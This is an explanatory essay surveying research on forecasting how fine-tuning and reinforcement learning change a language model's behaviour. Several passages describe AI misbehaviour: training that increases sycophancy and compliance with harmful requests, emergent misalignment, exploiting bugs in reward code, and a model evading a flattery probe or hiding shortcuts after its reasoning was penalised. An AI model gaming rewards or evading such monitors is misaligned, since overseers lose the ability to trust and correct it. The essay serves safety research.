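Fine-tuning makes forecasting harder because every dataset is different. For *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings. They used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. For each run, they recorded 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates, and 10 measurements from the first 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss fell. They then trained a standard statistical model on these to predict the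 run's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On 370 runs that the predictor had not seen, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its forecasts were within three points of the true score. The typical error rose to 3.50 points when the predictor used only the dataset's properties and to 3.38 when it used only the measurements from the trial steps, so the two kinds of information complement each other. The full method requires some training, but the 100 trial steps took about eight minutes, compared with roughly three hours for a full run.

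The scores varied widely, which made them easier to forecast. More than half of the test runs ended below 50%, and one failed run that Luo and colleagues examined scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Much of the predictor's success probably comes from recognising runs that damage the model. This can help a company avoid wasting money on such runs, but a company choosing between two sound datasets may care about a one-point difference, which is smaller than the predictor's typical error.

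The predictor also needs many finished runs to learn from. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, the typical error was 5.02 points. The researchers say that a substantially different model may need a new set of runs, and they warn against using the tool as a safety filter. It predicts whether fine-tuning will improve a model's test score, and a model that scores well can still flatter customers.

### The variation that remains

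Two training runs with the same data and settings can end differently, because the order of the examples and other details are random. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, study how much this limits any forecast. Let *R* be the final score, *I_c* what a forecaster knows after a trial of *c* steps, and *I*_∞ what the forecaster would know after watching the whole run. The average squared error of the best possible predictor is then

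$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\big]$$

No predictor can remove the first part. The second part shrinks as the trial gets longer, but under certain conditions it eventually shrinks no faster than

$$\frac{K}{c^{\alpha}}$$

where *K* and α depend on the task. At that rate, if α is 1, a trial has to be twice as long to halve the second part. If α is 0.25, it has to be 16 times as long.

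The researchers estimated these quantities from 1,500 runs for each combination of task and trial length. For SST-2, which asks whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, a trial of a few steps was nearly as informative as a longer one. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the uncertainty lasted much longer, so short trials gave unstable forecasts. In a third group of tasks, such as those with many wrong labels, longer trials barely helped because the first part of the error was so large.

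Taken literally, the formula makes the first part small for most tasks, because anyone who has watched the whole run has the final weights and can test them, which should leave only noise in the test. But a forecaster who must commit before training starts faces both parts. Suppose that half of all runs on a dataset produce an assistant that never flatters and half produce one that flatters 90% of the time. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 45%, which is wrong by 45 points every time. This example is extreme, but chance had a similar effect on the small bracket networks. A good forecaster would give the probability of each outcome instead of a single number.

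### Traits along a direction

To forecast how training will affect a named trait, a forecaster can examine the starting model's activations on the planned training data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They give a language model a description of the trait, and it writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. They then collect the starting model's responses under both kinds of instruction and subtract the average activation for one kind from the average for the other. The result is a direction *v*, called the persona vector.

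They then measure how far the training data would pull the model along this direction. Let *xᵢ* be a prompt in the dataset, *yᵢ* the response that the dataset gives, and *yᵢ′* the response that the untrained model would have written. If *a*(*x*, *y*) is the average activation over a response at a chosen layer, the projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big] \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

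The model's own responses matter because training changes only what the model doesn't already do. Suppose the retailer's logs average 3 along the sycophancy direction. If the assistant's own replies to the same customers also average 3, the projection difference is zero and training on the logs should not make the assistant more sycophantic. If its own replies average 1, the difference is 2, and the retailer should worry that training will make it more sycophantic.

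Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets that ranged from openly evil responses to wrong answers in mathematics. In the trained models, movement along a persona vector correlated with the corresponding trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Movement along the vectors for other traits also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the traits often changed together. The projection difference, which they could calculate before training, also strongly predicted the trait.

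When the training examples came from real chat logs, fine-tuning on those with the highest projection differences also strengthened the trait more than fine-tuning on random ones did. This was still true after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Projection difference can therefore find influences that a reader would miss.

A high correlation shows that the method ranks datasets well, but the retailer would need results from earlier fine-tuning runs to convert a projection difference into a rate of flattery. Many of the test datasets were built to contain bad behaviour, which spreads the results out and makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Someone also has to choose which trait to measure, because each persona vector measures only one.

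### Injecting the dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues, whose experiment with hidden preferences made a model favour Ronald Reagan, tried to simulate the effect of training without changing any weights. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training Data2Behavior, and their method Manipulating Data Features (MDF). MDF runs the training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token of each example. If *hᵢ* is this activation for example *i*, the method adds the average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

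$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The researchers do this at every layer, with α setting the strength, and then count how often the altered model shows the behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, the forecasts compare with the results of real fine-tuning as follows.

| Behaviour measured | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as its favourite animal | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
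| Names the UK as its favourite place | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Names Reagan as its favourite leader | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Names New York City as its favourite place | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe answers, after instructions that include safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers, after instructions without safety topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |

The panda and UK forecasts were good. The method also correctly predicted an effect for Reagan, but greatly underestimated its size. More data did not help. At strength 1, averaging four examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and averaging 256 gave 16.6%. On another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for the panda was 23.2%, but the true rate after training was 63.4%.

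The New York forecast got the direction of the change wrong, and the way the researchers chose the strength may explain why. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported what they call the best result, which seems to mean the highest rate. For the instructions that included safety topics, strength 1 gave 43.3%, closer to the true 41.9% than the reported forecast of 47.3%. If they always picked the highest rate, they could never have predicted a decrease, because strength 0 leaves the model unchanged.

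Some of the forecast increase in unsafe answers may also come from disturbing the model. With the same instructions, *subtracting* the average at strength 2 raised the rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. But adding random vectors lowered the rate to 35.7%, so not every disturbance has this effect.

MDF requires questions that would reveal the trait, but no description or examples of it. For example, a developer who never asks about leaders would not discover the trait involving Reagan. The researchers tested only datasets made up entirely of one kind of example. They expect the task to be harder when a few biased examples are mixed into ordinary data.

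### Preference data

When developers train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, comparing the two can help predict how training will change the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run both responses through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to find which features are active in each. They then test every feature for a statistically significant difference between preferred and rejected responses. If praise is more common in the preferred responses, training will probably increase it, whether or not anyone intended that. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of forecasting.

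This reasoning follows from a standard result about training that maximises a reward *r* while a penalty β discourages the model from moving far from its starting point π₀. The ideal outcome is a model that gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several concepts contribute to the reward independently, each one multiplies the probability separately. Suppose the warranty assistant praises the customer in 10% of its replies, praise adds 0.2 to the reward, and β is 0.1. The reward then multiplies the odds of praise by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises the rate from 10% to about 45%. If the assistant had praised customers in only 0.01% of its replies, the same reward would raise the rate to 0.07%. A forecast therefore depends on the starting model as well as the data. Real training stops short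 of the ideal outcome, and real concepts are rarely independent.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's announcement of this work, gives its forecasts an R² of 0.9 "against what the model actually learns". If *yⱼ* is the true change in behaviour *j*, *ŷⱼ* the forecast and *ȳ* the average change, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}$$

so a value of 0.9 means that the squared errors are a tenth of what someone would get by forecasting the average change every time. The announcement does not define what it compares. It could be the strength of features inside the trained model, or the share of replies in which a judge sees the behaviour, and only the second would directly tell the retailer how often its customers will get flattery. A few very large changes can also produce a high R² even when most of the smaller forecasts are poor.

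Bhalla and colleagues' main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. They report that training on it made a model easier to persuade to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traces this partly to pairs in which the request was presented as fiction and the preferred response complied. Before training, the model refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller; afterward, it tried to comply. When the researchers removed the responsible examples, the trained model refused again.

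The researchers had expected sycophancy to rise, but their tests showed almost no overall change. They then used the data to find a narrow exception, in which the trained model lavishly praised people who asked grand but meaningless questions about physics. A correct forecast of the average change would have missed this. The method also found a group of examples that taught the model to write fan fiction about flatulence killing fish, which nobody would have thought to test for.

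These cases are good evidence that the method can reveal unexpected effects, but weaker evidence of how often its predictions are correct, because the announcement does not include the number of predicted changes that failed to appear. The paper also includes a controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B in which the researchers planted five traits, including a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the data. They could substantially reduce each trait, though not with every technique. Because they knew what they had planted, the test mainly shows whether known traits can be reduced.

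The developer doesn't have to name a trait in advance, but the sparse autoencoder must contain a suitable feature, and somebody must recognise what that feature represents. The method also needs two responses to compare, and Goodfire has not yet extended it to supervised fine-tuning or to reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

### Replies to particular prompts

The simplest way to predict how a fine-tuned model will answer a question is to put some of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and then ask it the question. For questions similar to the examples, this often gives much the same answer as fine-tuning. It is less reliable for questions unlike the examples, where surprises are most likely. For instance, when researchers put the owl numbers in a prompt, the model did not show the preference for owls that fine-tuning on them produced.

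In early experiments, fine-tuning a model on examples of insecure code made it broadly misaligned, but putting such examples in the prompt did not. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that prompts could also cause broad misalignment if they contained enough examples of bad advice. With 64 examples, 2% to 17% of answers were misaligned, and with 256 the rate reached 58%. A forecaster who had tried only a few examples would have predicted that fine-tuning would not cause misalignment.

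Researchers have also trained models to get better at these predictions. They fine-tune copies of a model on many different datasets and record how each copy answers questions on other subjects. They then train the original model to give those answers when shown only a few examples from the matching dataset. If this works, the model can predict how fine-tuning on a new dataset would affect its answers on other subjects, without another fine-tuning run.

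One set of experiments used datasets containing bad advice on 100 subjects, such as careers and personal finance, with 50 subjects used for training and the other 50 held out for testing. The method failed with a model of half a billion parameters, which was too small for the choice of training data to make much difference. With a model of four billion parameters, it predicted the harmfulness of the answers better than putting examples in the prompt did. But the other combinations are easy to guess once someone has seen bad career advice lead to bad financial advice.

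A harder test used the dataset that associates numbers with places such as "Danzig". After fine-tuning on it, the model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. Before fine-tuning, with the examples only in its prompt, the model named Ukraine and Russia. The model trained to predict its own behaviour named Belgium and Montenegro, so it correctly predicted that the answers would change but got the new answers wrong. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers could not reproduce any generalisation that a person would find truly unpredictable, so they could not test the method on the cases where it would be most valuable.

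### A short trial run

An alternative to all these methods is to train a model for a short time and test it. The test results already reflect the starting weights, the data and the optimiser. Researchers can also question, steer and examine the partly trained model with any of the tools they use on finished models.

Fine-tuning a small model is often quick. In the panda and New York experiments on Qwen3-14B, the full fine-tuning runs took 42 and 28 minutes on one chip, and the MDF forecasts took about seven and a half minutes each. Forecasting would save the retailer at most about half an hour and give a much less accurate answer. On Gemma-3-12b-it, fine-tuning took around two hours and the forecasts took about 12 minutes.

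A fair comparison would give a trial run the same amount of compute as the forecast. MDF's forecasts for Qwen3-14B took 18% to 27% as long as full fine-tuning, so a comparable trial run would mean stopping training about a fifth or a quarter of the way through and asking the model about its favourite leader. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared their method with keyword searches, a judgement by GPT-4o and random vectors, but not with such a trial run.

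The *TuneAhead* experiments come closer. Extending the loss curve in a straight line from the first 100 steps gave a typical error of 7.43 points, five times that of the full method. Using the slope of the early loss curve as a predictor reduced the error to 3.33 points. But none of the baselines involved testing the partly trained model on the benchmark, which a practical developer might do first.

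Trial runs can also mislead. Some effects appear late, as the preference for peacocks did. A trial for a large pretraining run usually has to use a smaller model, which may not generalise in the same way. A trial of reinforcement learning may end before the model has discovered how to exploit a fault in the scoring. Developers also learn from a trial only what they test for afterwards, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT‑4o update.

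Goodfire uses this last point to argue for examining the data first. A method that finds strange examples before training can lead to tests that nobody would otherwise have written, and can identify which examples to remove. The method doesn't have to predict the size of an effect accurately for this purpose, because a trial run can measure it.

| Method | What it forecasts | What it needs first | Must someone name the trait? |
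|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Loss | Smaller runs with the same recipe | No trait involved |
| TuneAhead | Benchmark score | 100 training steps and hundreds of finished runs | No, but someone must choose the benchmark |
| Projection difference | Average shift in a trait | The starting model's own replies to the prompts in the data | Yes |
| MDF | Average rate of a behaviour | The starting model's activations on the data | Yes, through the choice of test questions |
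| Preference-data analysis | Average shifts in many concepts | Preferred and rejected responses, and a sparse autoencoder | No, but the autoencoder needs a feature for it |
| Examples in the prompt | Reply to a chosen prompt | A sample of the data | No, but someone must choose the prompt |
| Trained self-prediction | Reply to a chosen prompt | Many fine-tuning runs on other datasets | No, but someone must choose the prompt |
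| Short trial run | Anything the tests measure | Part of the planned run | Yes, unless the tests are open-ended |

### Serious failures

None of these methods can forecast the absence of serious failures. To do so, a forecaster would have to show before training that

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted input } x$$

where ε is the highest acceptable rate. The best score forecasts have a typical error of more than a percentage point, while developers may care about failures that happen once in a million conversations. A trait forecast averages over inputs, so it can miss a failure confined to a few of them, as the sycophancy about physics was.

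Anyone who can forecast individual replies also has to choose which inputs to check. The retailer could ask for the predicted replies to messages about dropped kettles, legal threats and every other case on its list, and reject the training data if any of those replies were dangerous. It would still need some reason to believe that no message missing from the list would get a worse reply.

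## What knowing the consequences in advance would require

To know before training that no customer will ever get a seriously harmful reply, the retailer would have to meet five requirements:

1. *Internal change.* Given the starting model and the planned data, it can say what training will change inside the model.
2. *Behaviour in real use.* Given those changes, it can say how the assistant will answer the messages that customers actually send.
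3. *Reinforcement learning.* It can do both even when the model writes the responses that it then learns from.
4. *Known error.* It knows how often forecasts of this kind are wrong, and by how much.
5. *Enough confidence.* The remaining chance of error is small enough for the decision at hand.

These requirements form a chain, so meeting one very well can't make up for failing another. Some existing forecasting methods, such as scaling laws, skip the internal change and predict an average result directly from the training setup. This works as long as the next training run resembles earlier ones. Researchers want a theory of the internal change because it might still hold when the data or the training method is new.

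### A circuit that forms suddenly

The best-studied internal change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a manual mentions the "Zephyr kettle", and the word "Zephyr" appears again a page later. At the first mention, an attention head in an early layer adds to the vector for "kettle" the information that the previous word was "Zephyr". At the second mention, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find "kettle" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions.

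In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, as in-context learning improves. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) count this finding as a success in *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of training. But research since Olsson's study has found that in some settings in-context learning disappears again as training continues, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it. Barez and colleagues also describe induction heads that change function. A forecast therefore has to cover both whether a mechanism will form and how long it will last.

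Researchers discovered induction heads in trained models before they traced how the heads formed. They can now predict that a new transformer will probably develop them, but mainly because earlier ones did. There is some evidence about which training data leads to in-context learning. In experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, networks trained on invented sequences learned in context only when items recurred in bursts and many kinds of item were rare. When the same content was spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their weights. One could apply that rule to a new dataset before training, though it comes from tasks much simpler than language.

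### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability studies how structures form in a model during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Its main measurement is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which describes how tightly the data constrains the weights.

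Take a trained network and consider all nearby settings of its weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Let *V*(ε) be the volume that these settings occupy. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where *c* is a constant. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*². The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)² instead, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings with a loss below ε then fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The second network still has two weights, but the data constrains only their sum. A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and researchers often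 treat it as a sign of a simpler solution.

Nobody can calculate this volume for a large network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) use an estimate based on random sampling:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here *w*\* stands for the trained weights, *Lₙ* is the loss on *n* examples, and the average is over random settings *w* near *w*\*. The number β controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with a low loss. If most nearby settings do almost as well as the trained ones, the average rise in loss is small, and so is the estimate.

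The coefficient might help to predict sudden changes because of a result about Bayesian inference, a method that weighs all possible settings of the weights against the evidence. After *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *L* is the region's loss per example. Suppose solution A has a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a coefficient of 30 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. B becomes the favourite when 0.01*n* exceeds 20 ln *n*, at about 20,000 examples. Until then, A's simplicity outweighs B's accuracy, and then the preference switches quite suddenly.

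However, forecasting the switch would require already knowing both solutions and their coefficients. Moreover, developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. There is some evidence that the two favour similar solutions, but no proof.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while they trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. By step 900, it had learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. The early-layer heads of the induction circuit then developed, and the induction heads appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. They found no significant change in the model during the last stage. The coefficient fell during the third stage, which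 existing theories of network development don't explain.

Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to detect that something is changing before they know what to look for. But Hoogland and colleagues calculated it from checkpoints of a finished training run. They showed only that the stages coincide with changes in the model, and left open whether one causes the other.

It is also hard to measure in larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 public checkpoints, learned to match brackets. They found that the usual sampling method either moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed, or kept them so close to their starting values that the result reflected only the researchers' assumptions. They therefore used only sampling settings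 that preserved the predictions, and compared the geometry with a bracket circuit they had identified by intervention.

Each component's causal effect and the sensitivity of the model's predictions to that component's weights changed together from one checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so a developer tracking this sensitivity would learn that the model was changing, but much less about which component was responsible. Two other measurements were more specific to individual components.

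### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same theory to make predictions and then tested them by training new models. They start from a measurement called a susceptibility, which describes how a small increase in one kind of training example would affect some aspect of a model's structure. If χ is the table of all these effects, *dh* a small change in the mix of data and *dμ* the resulting change in structure, then

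$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

To bring about a chosen structural change, they solve this equation backwards for *dh*.

Their first experiment concerned the induction circuit in a small language model. They predicted that giving more weight to certain tokens, mostly in repeated phrases, would make the circuit form sooner, and that giving them less weight would delay or prevent it. They trained four models with each of four weightings. When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they had four times the usual weight, induction heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Someone without the theory could have guessed the direction of this effect, since a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so.

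The second experiment is harder to guess. It used the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data perfectly. When two solutions have the same loss, the theory favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than that of the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in the weight of string *x* is proportional to

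$$\chi_x^{\text{count}} - \chi_x^{\text{nest}}$$

if the aim is to produce networks that follow the nesting rule. Both rules give every added string the same label, so the new data does not directly teach the networks which rule to use.

They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings that only the counting rule accepts. With the original data, the networks correctly rejected these strings 31% of the time on average. Adding strings such as "(())))", which would be properly nested without the last two brackets, reduced the average to 0.4%, and all 100 networks followed the counting rule. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets instead raised it to 49.7%. Both changes were in the predicted direction.

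The prediction about nearly equal strings came true, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had expected these strings to raise the counting rule's coefficient. Instead, the strings lowered both rules' coefficients, and lowered the nesting rule's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory describes very small changes in the data, while the changes they made were larger.

This is good evidence that a theory of internal structure can predict what retraining will produce. But the researchers chose the strings by studying 30 finished networks, so they knew both possible rules and what each looked like inside a network. A company training the first model of its kind has no such networks to study, and may not know which solutions are possible.

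### A physics of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers are developing a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They observe that anyone training a model can record every weight, gradient and example, but these interact in complicated ways. Their evidence that simple laws exist anyway includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, useful results about infinitely large networks, and patterns that recur across many models.

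One of these patterns concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the loss is ½*hw*² for a single weight *w*, where *h* is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

If *h* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In real networks, when each step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. If the learning rate η is 0.01, one can predict before the run that sharpness will level off near 200. Researchers first noticed this plateau in experiments and later worked out much of the reason for it.

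However, developers don't train an assistant to reach a particular sharpness. Simon and colleagues say that the most regular quantities are averages over many weights or examples, and they seek accurate predictions of average behaviour, not guarantees about the worst case. No theory can reliably predict from the data and architecture even how quickly loss will fall with scale. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. In this comparison, flattery belongs to psychology, the field farthest from their theory.

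Biderman and colleagues want theories that predict properties such as bias, memorisation and safety. They judge progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting how training will turn out, intervening while it is under way, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen result. They write that researchers rarely say before training what they expect a model to do.

In one good example of prediction, researchers said before testing that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it. Predicting *which* passages a large model will memorise is still an open problem. Researchers have tried using smaller models and partly trained versions of the large one. The partly trained versions did better, but neither method was good enough.

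It may be easier to predict some of what a model won't know. Barez and colleagues describe a project in which researchers trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. If a fact is absent from the training data and can't be worked out from the rest, a developer can be fairly confident that the model won't know it, but less confident about what the model will do if a user supplies the fact in a prompt.

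### From internal change to real use

A correct account of the data and the internal change can still lead to a wrong forecast of behaviour. Nadaf measured how the first update would shift a model's leaning towards misaligned answers. This measurement predicted later shifts in that leaning quite well, but it did not predict how often the model would write such answers.

Biderman and colleagues describe a problem of this kind that looks simple. Suppose a developer wants the share of women an image generator shows in each profession to match official employment statistics. No known training method achieves this, including the obvious one of using the same proportions in the training pictures.

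Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A forecast about one attention head could therefore be wrong even if the model behaves exactly as expected, while a forecast of the algorithm would still be useful. But the retailer would also need to know which messages its customers have yet to write will trigger the algorithm, and how the rest of the network will process them.

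### When a model writes its own training data

In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples exist before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes them as it goes. In the simplest version, the average update to the weights θ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and π_θ is the model's current distribution of responses. Each update changes this distribution, and so changes the examples for the next one. To forecast the data for the thousandth update, one would have to forecast the effects of the first 999.

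A rare discovery can make a large difference. Suppose the reward has a bug that gives full marks to any reply containing a certain phrase, and the starting model writes that phrase once in 100,000 responses. In a trial with 10,000 responses, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The phrase is almost certain to appear in a full run with a million responses, even if training never makes it more common first. Once training rewards it, the phrase may quickly become common.

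Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that reinforcement learning is therefore much harder to anticipate than training on fixed examples. Developers would have to consider every possible interaction between the model and its environment, which the essay calls "basically impossible" at scale. That is true of a complete forecast, but developers can make some forecasts without knowing the order in which the model will discover things. If the model can easily get full marks by cheating, and training continues for long enough, cheating will probably become common. Developers can look for ways to cheat the scoring code by checking it themselves and by having another model search for them.

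### Knowing the error and the stakes

A forecast of 2% flattery could mean anything from "almost certainly between 1% and 3%" to "probably below 20%". Researchers usually find out which by comparing many earlier forecasts with what happened. This works for fine-tuning small models, where they can afford hundreds of runs, but large runs are too expensive to repeat that many times.

Suppose a developer has forecast 20 large runs and missed no serious failures. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true rate of misses could still be almost 14%. Even this assumes that the next run resembles the previous 20. A new kind of data or a much more capable model could make the forecasts worse without any sign of this in the past record.

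How small the error must be depends on the decision. If a training run would bring a benefit *B* and a failure would cost *C*, a simple rule is to go ahead only if the probability of failure *p* satisfies

$$p < \frac{B}{C}$$

If fine-tuning would save the retailer £100,000 and a failure would cost £1 million in refunds, the retailer can accept any probability of failure below 10%. If a more powerful system could cause £10 billion of damage for the same benefit, the limit is one in 100,000. A forecast with a 5% chance of error would be good enough for the retailer but useless for the developer of the more powerful system. METR's reviewers made a related distinction when they accepted Anthropic's low estimate of risk as a best guess, but did not accept that its report had confidently established it.

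### Whether one has to run it to know

More fundamentally, the only way to find out what training will produce may be to train the model. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A model's behaviour depends on its final weights.
2. Training produces these weights through a long series of updates, each of which starts from the result of the one before.
3. No calculation can find the final weights with much less work than making all the updates.
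4. Nobody can know how the model will behave without knowing its final weights.

If all four are true, anyone who wants to know how the model will behave must run the training or do an equal amount of work. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls processes without a shortcut computationally irreducible. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million, by contrast, has a shortcut, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total in a few steps instead of a million.

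The premises that the final weights determine behaviour and that updates depend on one another are hard to dispute. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to the weights, and Simon and colleagues describe simplified networks for which one exists. But it would be surprising if anyone found one for a large language model trained on ordinary text.

The argument fails at the fourth premise, at least for some kinds of behaviour. Developers already use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before its final weights exist. Simon and colleagues give a similar example from physics. Calculating the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but engineers can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single number, calculated from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

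A perfect simulator would take the planned data and compute exactly the weights that training would produce. If running it cost as much as training, the developer would save nothing, because the result would be the same trained model. The simulator might add some safety by keeping the model off the internet during reinforcement learning, but the developer could also isolate an ordinary training run.

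The developer would also still have to test or interpret the predicted weights to learn what the model does, with all the difficulties people already have with finished models. A perfect prediction of the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing the consequences of training. A useful forecast has to describe behaviour and take less computation than the training run.

Whether such forecasts are possible depends largely on whether the details average out. Nobody can predict each of 10,000 coin tosses, but the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Average loss is similar because it combines many small successes and failures. The rate of flattery over thousands of ordinary conversations might be similar too. The details don't average out when training amplifies a chance event, such as the model first discovering a bug in the reward, or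 when a failure depends on one unusual message.

Where chance decides the result of training, as it did in the bracket networks, one run would not be enough to predict the result of a second. A forecaster could still estimate the probability of each result, and irreducibility does not rule that out.

The uncertainty may also shrink during training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that copy a model partway through training, then continue training each copy with different random noise. Copies made early can end up with quite different solutions, while copies made later tend to reach closely related ones. A developer who can't forecast the result before training may therefore be able to forecast it partway through, while there is still time to change the training.

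### Correcting a model during training

Goodfire proposes relying less on predicting the results of training and more on guiding training as it happens. Its essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which follows a plan without checking the results, like a heater on a timer. Goodfire wants training to work more like a thermostat, which measures the temperature and adjusts the heat. In this approach, which it calls intentional design, developers would use interpretability tools to see what the model is learning from each example and keep only what they want it to learn.

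The essay's example is a text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches a model both maths and pirate speech. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Let *f_{i,t}* be the strength of feature *i* at token *t*, φ*ᵢ* its direction, and *g_t* the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at that token. The feature's share of the update, averaged over *T* tokens, is

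$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(\phi_i \cdot g_t)$$

A developer can read the labels of the features with the largest shares and decide to remove pirate speech. But deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, though its current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours.

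Such correction requires forecasting only the next few updates, which is much easier than forecasting a whole run. It also requires a detector for the unwanted behaviour, and training against a detector can teach the model to evade it. Suppose a probe gives high scores to activations that accompany flattery, and training penalises high scores. The model can lower its score by flattering less or by representing flattery in a way the probe doesn't recognise, and training will reinforce either solution. Similarly, when Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, the penalty reduced how often the model mentioned shortcuts but not how often it took them.

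Goodfire addresses this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes a response, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. Rearranging its own activations doesn't affect the score, so the model in training can improve it only by writing something different. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations.

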